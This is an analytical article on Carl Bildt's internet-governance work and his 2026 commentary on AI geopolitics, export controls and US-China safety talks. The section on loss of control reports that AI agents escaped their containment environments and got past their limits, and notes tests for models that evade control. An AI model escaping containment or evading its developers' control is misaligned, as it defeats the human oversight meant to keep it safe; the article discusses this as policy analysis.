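As foreign minister, Bildt made internet freedom a theme of Swedish diplomacy. Sweden led a group of countries, including Brazil, Nigeria, Tunisia, Turkey and the United States, that drafted a UN Human Rights Council resolution affirming that people have the same rights online as offline, above all freedom of expression. The council adopted it by consensus on 5 July 2012, with China joining despite reservations. The resolution is not binding, and a government that censors newspapers can support it without changing its conduct. Its value was in rejecting the argument that human rights law did not apply to the internet at all.

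Critics pointed to Sweden's own surveillance. In 2008, when Bildt was foreign minister, the Riksdag passed a government bill that allowed the signals intelligence agency, FRA, to intercept traffic in cables that cross the Swedish border. After public protest, the government added safeguards, including a special court to approve interception. The objection became stronger in 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, showed how closely FRA worked with the Americans.

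Bildt replied that a state may monitor communications if it accepts limits. At a conference on cyberspace in Seoul in October 2013, he named seven: legality, a legitimate aim, necessity, proportionality, judicial authority, transparency and public oversight. Such limits do distinguish Sweden from a state that spies on dissidents, but Sweden did not fully meet them. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted the main features of the Swedish system but found that it violated the right to privacy. Among other faults, the law did not require the authorities to consider people's privacy before sharing intercepted material with foreign partners, and people had no effective way to have interception reviewed afterwards.

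### The Global Commission and its three futures

Two think tanks, Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) and Britain's Chatham House, launched the Global Commission on Internet Governance in January 2014, with Bildt as chair. Its 29 members included Joseph Nye, an American scholar of international relations; Michael Chertoff, a former US secretary of homeland security; David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency; and Marietje Schaake, a Dutch member of the European Parliament. A network of researchers wrote more than 50 papers for the commission, and pollsters surveyed over 23,000 internet users in 24 countries and territories.

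Bildt presented the final report in June 2016 at a meeting of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich market economies, in Cancún, Mexico. The Global Commission on Internet Governance's *One Internet* (2016) describes three possible futures:

- In a "dangerous and broken" cyberspace, crime, surveillance and government restrictions become so costly that people stop using the network.
- With "uneven and unequal gains", some countries and users prosper while more than three billion people stay offline. Trade barriers and censorship split the network and could cost a country over 1 percent of GDP a year.
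- With "broad, unprecedented progress", billions more people come online safely, and connected devices add up to $11.1 trillion to the world economy by 2025.

The commissioners meant these scenarios to prompt a choice and did not estimate how likely each one was. Some of the figures should be read with caution. In the worst case, cybercrime costs as much as $3 trillion a year by 2020, but a later chapter warns against alarm at raw totals. In one company's data, attacks fell by about 40 percent between 2012 and 2014 when adjusted for growth in web traffic.

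### Encryption, privacy, attacks and fragmentation

The Global Commission on Internet Governance opposed encryption "back doors", deliberate weaknesses that let the authorities read protected messages. Criminals and foreign spies can find the same weaknesses, and banks and governments depend on the same encryption as everyone else. The commissioners accepted that companies should hand over data under a lawful order if this did not unreasonably endanger other people's security. They noted that the police could still use metadata, such as call records and phone locations, most of which is not encrypted. Metadata does not help investigators who need the content of a message, and the report left hard cases to further talks.

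The rules for surveillance resembled those Bildt had listed in Seoul. Governments should state their purposes in advance, act under public laws with independent oversight, and give foreigners the same protection as their own citizens. They should not spy for domestic political advantage, industrial espionage or repression. The commissioners also treated companies' data collection as a threat to privacy. They wanted users to be able to pay for a service instead of giving up their personal information, and they wanted companies to compensate people after a security breach.

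"One Internet" urged UN members to agree not to attack the internet's core infrastructure and to list other assets and services as off limits. Such a pact would be hard to enforce because, as the report acknowledged, attackers can route an operation through other countries or imitate someone else's methods.

On fragmentation, the commissioners mainly criticised data localisation laws, which make companies store data inside a country. Several governments had turned to such laws after the Snowden leaks. The commissioners argued that local storage gives poor protection against foreign spies, who can infect a server or intercept data in transit, and makes domestic surveillance easier. They accepted it for sensitive government data. Their best example of a national measure affecting other countries was Pakistan's attempt to block YouTube in 2008. The instructions that diverted traffic away from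 the site leaked into other countries' networks and cut off users there too.

### Algorithms

The report covers algorithms that rank search results, select news, set credit scores and screen job applicants. The commissioners warned that these algorithms can carry hidden values and discriminate, and that outsiders cannot check them because most are trade secrets. They cited a 2012 experiment in which Facebook changed the emotional content shown to about 700,000 users without telling them. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly more negative ones.

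The Global Commission on Internet Governance preferred "algorithmic verifiability", under which companies would disclose enough for outsiders to test a system's effects without publishing its code. If Google revealed exactly how it ranks pages, firms that sell higher rankings could manipulate the results for everyone. The commissioners also suggested human intervention where an automated decision could do serious harm, and new rules on liability for such decisions. But they formally recommended only that governments, companies, civil society and technologists study the effects of algorithms together.

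### Why not leave it to governments?

Engineers and companies built the internet without a central authority. Private firms own most of the networks. Volunteers in the Internet Engineering Task Force write the common technical standards, and ICANN coordinates names and addresses. Network operators follow the standards because they gain by connecting with each other. Governments still make laws on crime, privacy and trade. This arrangement is usually called "multi-stakeholder" governance, which the commissioners defined as a model in which everyone affected can take part but no single interest can take control.

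Governments had clashed over it at a 2012 UN telecommunications conference in Dubai, where some wanted a larger role for states. Bildt and his colleagues opposed this, mainly because a rule made in one country can damage networks elsewhere, as Pakistan's did, and the people who run the networks are best placed to foresee it. They also argued that policies last longer when those affected have had a say. The model's weakness is that taking part requires time, money and expertise, so it is much easier for large companies than for ordinary users. Bildt had met that problem at ICANN, and the commission admitted that the institutions could look like "an exclusive club".

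The commission could be criticized on similar grounds. It drew members from every inhabited continent, but none from Russia or mainland China, the main advocates of state control. The Register's *Top boffins detail how to save the open internet from breaking itself* praised the report as a summary but found little new in it, and accused it of "preaching to the converted". The report gave three pages to the shared model, one page to a larger role for the UN, and one paragraph to strong government control. The criticism is fair, because the commissioners barely explained why the Chinese and Russian governments wanted something different, even though they themselves complained that debates on internet governance ignored power politics.

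### What became of the recommendations

On 1 October 2016, within months of the report, the US government gave up its oversight of the internet's central address functions and left them to ICANN and the technical community, as the commission had urged. It had announced the plan in 2014, so the report supported the change but did not start it.

The EU later adopted rules close to several of the other proposals. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to undergo independent audits and share data with approved researchers, much as Bildt's commission had envisaged for algorithms. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 makes manufacturers responsible for the security of connected products. Many other groups had asked for such laws, and it is hard to show that the EU adopted them because of Bildt's commission.

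Some governments later acted against the advice on encryption in "One Internet". Australia passed a law in 2018 that lets the authorities order companies to help them access encrypted messages. In 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest protection for cloud backups from British users after their government secretly demanded access.

The hope of a single internet fared worst. In 2019 Russia passed a law allowing it to route traffic centrally and cut its networks off from the rest of the world, and in 2022 it blocked Facebook and Instagram after invading Ukraine. The commission had wanted more countries to join the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty. Instead, in December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a new cybercrime treaty that Russia had first proposed.

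## ECFR co-chair and commentator: what Bildt says about AI

### Platforms and interests

Bildt has held no Swedish office since 2014. He now works with think tanks and writes a newspaper column and a blog. This work brings him into contact with officials and researchers and gives him his own audience.

ECFR lists Bildt as co-chair of its Council, a network of several hundred politicians, officials, writers and business people. The co-chairs are the Council's public leaders, and Bildt held the post by 2023, when Project Syndicate named it in his author profile. ECFR, founded in 2007, has offices in several European capitals, publishes research on foreign policy and argues for a more united Europe. In early December 2026 Bildt attended an ECFR board meeting in Berlin on the coming European elections. He then went to the Doha Forum in Qatar, where ECFR hosted discussions and met Iran's foreign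 minister, according to Bildt (2026), in *Om dialoger i Doha, allt mer oro kring AI och säkerhet*.

He is also a trustee of RAND, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that works mostly for the US government. Trustees oversee RAND and do not carry out its research, but the seat gives Bildt access to its experts. In his post *Om AI och cybersäkerhet, mötet i Shenzhen, nervositet och spänning i närområdet* (2026), he describes hours of board briefings on AI and cybersecurity and says RAND can try out models more powerful than those on general release.

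Bildt has also been a senior adviser to the Wallenberg Foundations, which pay for much of Swedish research, including a national programme on AI. The foundations are the main owners of Investor, a holding company with large stakes in Ericsson and Saab. In 2025 Wallenberg companies joined Ericsson, Saab and others to set up an AI computing company in Sweden. The Wallenberg group would therefore gain if Europe acted on Bildt's warnings about dependence on American technology, though that is no reason to reject them.

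In 2009 Bildt began writing for Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion columns to newspapers worldwide, and by November 2023 he had published 118 columns there. Most of what he says about AI appears on his Swedish-language blog, *Alla Dessa Dagar* ("All These Days"). In 2026 he usually posted on Sundays, covering the week's wars, summits and elections quickly and leaving in his typos. He often gives AI only a few paragraphs, so a single word in these posts is weak evidence of his views.

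Bildt was interested in AI before 2026. "One Internet" had dealt with algorithms ten years earlier, and he says he has often quoted Henry Kissinger's remark that AI may be the last scientific advance humans make, because AI will make the later ones. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people needed to make.

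### American models and European dependence

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. American companies make most of them, and Bildt complained in June that the US government can decide who may use them.

On 9 June Anthropic, an American AI company, released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It had safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Four days later the White House used export controls to cut off foreign users. In *Om toppmöten med både G7 och EU*, Bildt (2026) called the cutoff a cold shower and wrote that it signalled to the outside world that "we cannot rely on having access to these advanced American AI models". He expected many users to turn to Chinese models that perform almost as well, and others to call for European models, which he thought would be much easier to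 call for than to build.

By his account, the ban covered everyone outside the United States and foreign citizens living there. American export law makes this possible by treating the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. The rule normally exempts permanent residents, though Bildt does not distinguish them from other foreigners. The ban probably did not last, since Anthropic made a successor, Fable 5.2, generally available in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Even a short ban supports his main point, because a hospital or bank that builds its work around an American model has to plan for losing it overnight.

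Bildt (2026) was wrong about an earlier episode in *Allra mest om AI och dess olika konsekvenser*, his longest post on AI. He claims that the US administration found Anthropic's Mythos model so dangerous that it temporarily banned its spread. Anthropic itself restricted the model in April, citing its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, as Epoch AI (2026) recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* The error makes the government look more consistently restrictive than it was. Foreign users who weren't selected had no access in either case, but they can negotiate with a cautious company, while a government ban would leave them to rely on diplomacy or develop their own model.

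In the same July post, Bildt wrote that Europe was "palpably behind". He said the European Commission's AI initiatives had left few traces apart from regulation, and that Mistral, the leading European developer, was impressive but not at the front and needed a lot of capital.

He made one exception, the Dutch company ASML, and thought nothing in Europe had greater strategic importance. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, and every producer of the most advanced chips depends on them. By Bildt's figures, ASML builds about sixty of these machines a year, each from around 100,000 parts supplied by some 5,000 firms.

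ASML gives Europe less bargaining power than this suggests. The light source in its most advanced machines comes from a subsidiary in San Diego, which gives the US government a say over where the machines go. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never allowed their sale to China. Europe could hardly threaten to withhold the machines from the United States without putting ASML at risk.

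Bildt thinks Europe should address its weakness by becoming more competitive, and he opposes trade barriers. In June he argued that making Chinese cars more expensive in Europe does not make European cars better, and he repeated the general point in October. But he called the necessary reforms "well known" without listing them, so it is hard to tell how he would pay for a European frontier model, or whether he thinks Europe should build one.

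### Cheap Chinese models and the race for the lead

Bildt has taken part in war games about what might happen if China were first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). He explains the term as "AI with superintelligence", but AGI usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, while superintelligence means one that is far better. The difference matters in such a game because a country with the first human-level system might have only a short lead, while the frightening scenarios usually assume that the system quickly becomes much more capable than its rivals.

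He found the scenarios terrifying but saw reason to question some of them. In his July post he also wrote "Staying ahead of China is absolutely decisive", but the sentence comes in a passage on how Americans discuss national security, and he goes on to explain how fear drives American policy, so he seems to be summarizing their view rather than giving his own. A month later he mocked a US ban on Chinese robots that apparently covered small robot vacuum cleaners, which he found hard to see as a security threat.

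Most American companies keep their best models closed and charge for access. Bildt thought they had to, because the five biggest were investing $500–600 billion that year. Chinese companies more often publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, adapt and run on their own machines. Bildt calls these models "open source", but their developers often don't release the training data and code. He predicted that the models would appeal to much of the world because they are far cheaper and only a few months behind.

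They also address the problem that the Fable ban exposed, because no government can switch off a model that a user has already downloaded. The user still depends on a Chinese company for the next version. Bildt does not discuss the drawbacks, such as the censorship that Chinese law requires of public AI services, or the difficulty of finding hidden flaws in someone else's model.

In November he reported that people at RAND spoke of an American lead of six to nine months. Early in 2026, Epoch AI similarly estimated that Chinese models had lagged by an average of seven months since 2023. Bildt argued in July that limits on chip sales slow China down but push it to develop its own technology.

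His robot figures are less reliable. In August he wrote that China installs and builds as many robots as the rest of the world. That is about right for factory robots, since the International Federation of Robotics counted 54 percent of new installations in China in 2024. But in July he put Chinese production of humanoid robots at about a million a year. The research firm Omdia counted some 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025. Output would have had to grow more than seventyfold to reach his figure, so he may have mistaken a forecast for current production.

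Bildt wrote that the Chinese treat AI as a promise and are putting it to use across their economy faster, while Americans increasingly see it as a threat to their jobs, electricity bills and surroundings. In *Om amerikanskt mellanårsval, nervösa marknader, desperat Trump, EU-toppmöte* (Bildt 2026), he named worry about AI as one of the two main issues in the November midterm elections. Voters then sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on them, Political Wire (2026) reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*.

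He also claimed that AI investment now drives the American economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) describes a smaller effect, estimating that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent with the accompanying stock market boom.

On jobs, Bildt pointed to youth unemployment of around 20 percent in China and saw American trends heading the same way. The Chinese figure is weak evidence about AI, because the rate had already passed 21 percent in June 2023, when few employers there used the new AI models. The American evidence is stronger. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers.

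### Loss of control and cyberattacks

By August Bildt was more worried about the technology itself. In *Om nya AI-risker, om en värld av AI och robotar*, Bildt (2026) describes several recent cases in which advanced AI agents from American and Chinese companies escaped the closed environments meant to contain them. The companies dealt with each case, but he asks whether anyone could regain control if they failed next time, and answers that hardly anyone knows. He argues that if models can break loose now, there is every reason to worry about what they will be able to do in a year or two.

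He went too far in adding that models had already begun to develop themselves in ways that are hard to control. In a post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic (2026) estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, but under human supervision. The share had been below 1 percent in February, so the speed of the change supports his concern even if his description is inaccurate.

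He heard similar worries at RAND in November. The race with China had often dominated the discussion of AI at earlier meetings, but this time people were more concerned about the technology itself. Experts told him that efforts to make ever more powerful models safe were falling behind. They also talked about breakthroughs in mathematics and medicine.

The most concrete problem he brought back was that new AI tools find cybersecurity flaws much faster than people can repair them, which gives attackers more ways in until the repairs are made. Bildt called this a "structural vulnerability" and warned that states could exploit it too. He accepted the White House's assurance that the autumn's incidents were unconnected.

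Two days after that post, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. It described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). This fits Bildt's account of the danger, since delays in repair matter more when attacks are cheap and frequent, but not his talk of "entirely new possibilities" for intruders. Epoch AI's review of Mythos found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

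On 6 December Bildt added that the newest models might be able to break advanced encryption, a risk that he said had come up publicly only in the past week. He did not name a result. The best-known candidate came about a month earlier, in early November, when Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old form of encryption and digital signature, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). American standards have required longer keys since the end of 2013. If Bildt meant this work, the threat is to systems that nobody has updated, and the work does not show that AI can read messages protected by modern encryption.

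### The case for talks between Washington and Beijing

Bildt considers a global dialogue on AI safety one of the most important questions of the day. He wrote in August that the United States and China must start talking seriously and that Europe must have a role. He reasons that neither the US nor the Chinese government can remove the danger alone, because developers in both countries have seen their models get past their limits and nobody yet knows how to regain control.

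He had met Americans who oppose every step in this direction because they see it as a Chinese attempt to slow the United States down. He replied that an "almost panicky fear" of losing the lead drives them, and that he hoped the summer's incidents would make them take the danger more seriously. This describes his opponents' motives but doesn't answer their argument. If American companies held back under an agreement and Chinese companies secretly did not, the United States could lose its lead of six to nine months.

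Jojje Olsson, a Swedish journalist who writes about China, put the difficulty more sharply in *AI är det nya geopolitiska vapnet* (2026), an article in the magazine of the free-market think tank Timbro. Olsson argues that slowing down without a Chinese agreement would be dangerous and that such an agreement is very unlikely. China's foreign ministry had dismissed recent warnings from American AI leaders as scaremongering. Bildt can answer that he is asking for a dialogue, which is much less than a binding limit. Two governments can warn each other about a runaway model, or compare testing methods, without either slowing down.

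Diplomacy that autumn made some progress towards this. In *Om Trumps reträtt om Grönland, FN:s generalförsamling, toppmöte i Washington*, just before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, Bildt (2026) called for talks on AI guardrails, which he judged probably the most important single issue the summit could advance. He feared that opponents of talks had already won Donald Trump over. American and Chinese negotiators did discuss AI during trade consultations that weekend, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

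At the summit the two sides agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a separate dialogue on AI for November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bildt had been too pessimistic about the talks but right about the president's doubts. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to Reuters's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

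In that story, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not cover who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

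Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But it concerns what armies choose to delegate to machines, so the September channel is more useful for addressing Bildt's main worry, which is a model that escapes the company that made it.

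Bildt's post three days later was about the three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin and did not mention the AI agreement. He considered Putin the winner because the meeting made Russia look like the equal of two much stronger powers. Kurtenbach, Leung and Madhani (2026), in *Takeaways from the historic summit between Trump, Xi and Putin*, likewise found the meeting more symbolic than substantive.

He returned to the subject in Doha on 6 December, after a public speech by Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. According to Bildt, she warned of the dangers of rapidly improving models and said that dealing with them must include talks and agreements with China. Much of her speech matched what he had heard less officially at RAND.

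Bildt thought the message was aimed mainly at the United States, where the "Nvidia affair" had strengthened opponents of cooperation. The board of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was investigating reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been involved with a woman whom US security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China called the accusation a smear, and Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that secrets had been compromised.

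### What Bildt leaves open

Bildt has not set out what an agreement should contain, though others have been more specific. Olsson reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a deal with Beijing on testing before release and on how fast companies may let AI improve itself. Bildt writes of guardrails, dialogue and, in December, agreements, but does not name any dangerous capability that both countries should test for or any limit they should observe. He wants a role for Europe without saying whether it should join the talks, host them or contribute expertise. He also says little about what each side might offer the other, despite his years of negotiating in the Balkans.

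He does not discuss verification either, although the American objection depends on it. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but they cannot tell from outside a data centre what its computers are training, and anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy them. Monitoring large purchases of AI chips might help, but it would require China to open its facilities to foreigners while American export controls are pushing it to make its own chips.

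The posts also do not discuss alignment, the technical work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. Bildt reports that safety efforts lag behind, but does not say which methods exist, how well they work or who should pay for better ones. A treaty could require companies to test a model for signs that it will evade control, but it would achieve little if the tests could not detect those signs.

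He also does not say whether development should pause. In December he warned that the recent cyber incidents were only the beginning unless AI development "in one way or another is brought under control". He has not said whether he would support governments doing that by halting the training of stronger models, licensing it, or requiring tests before release.
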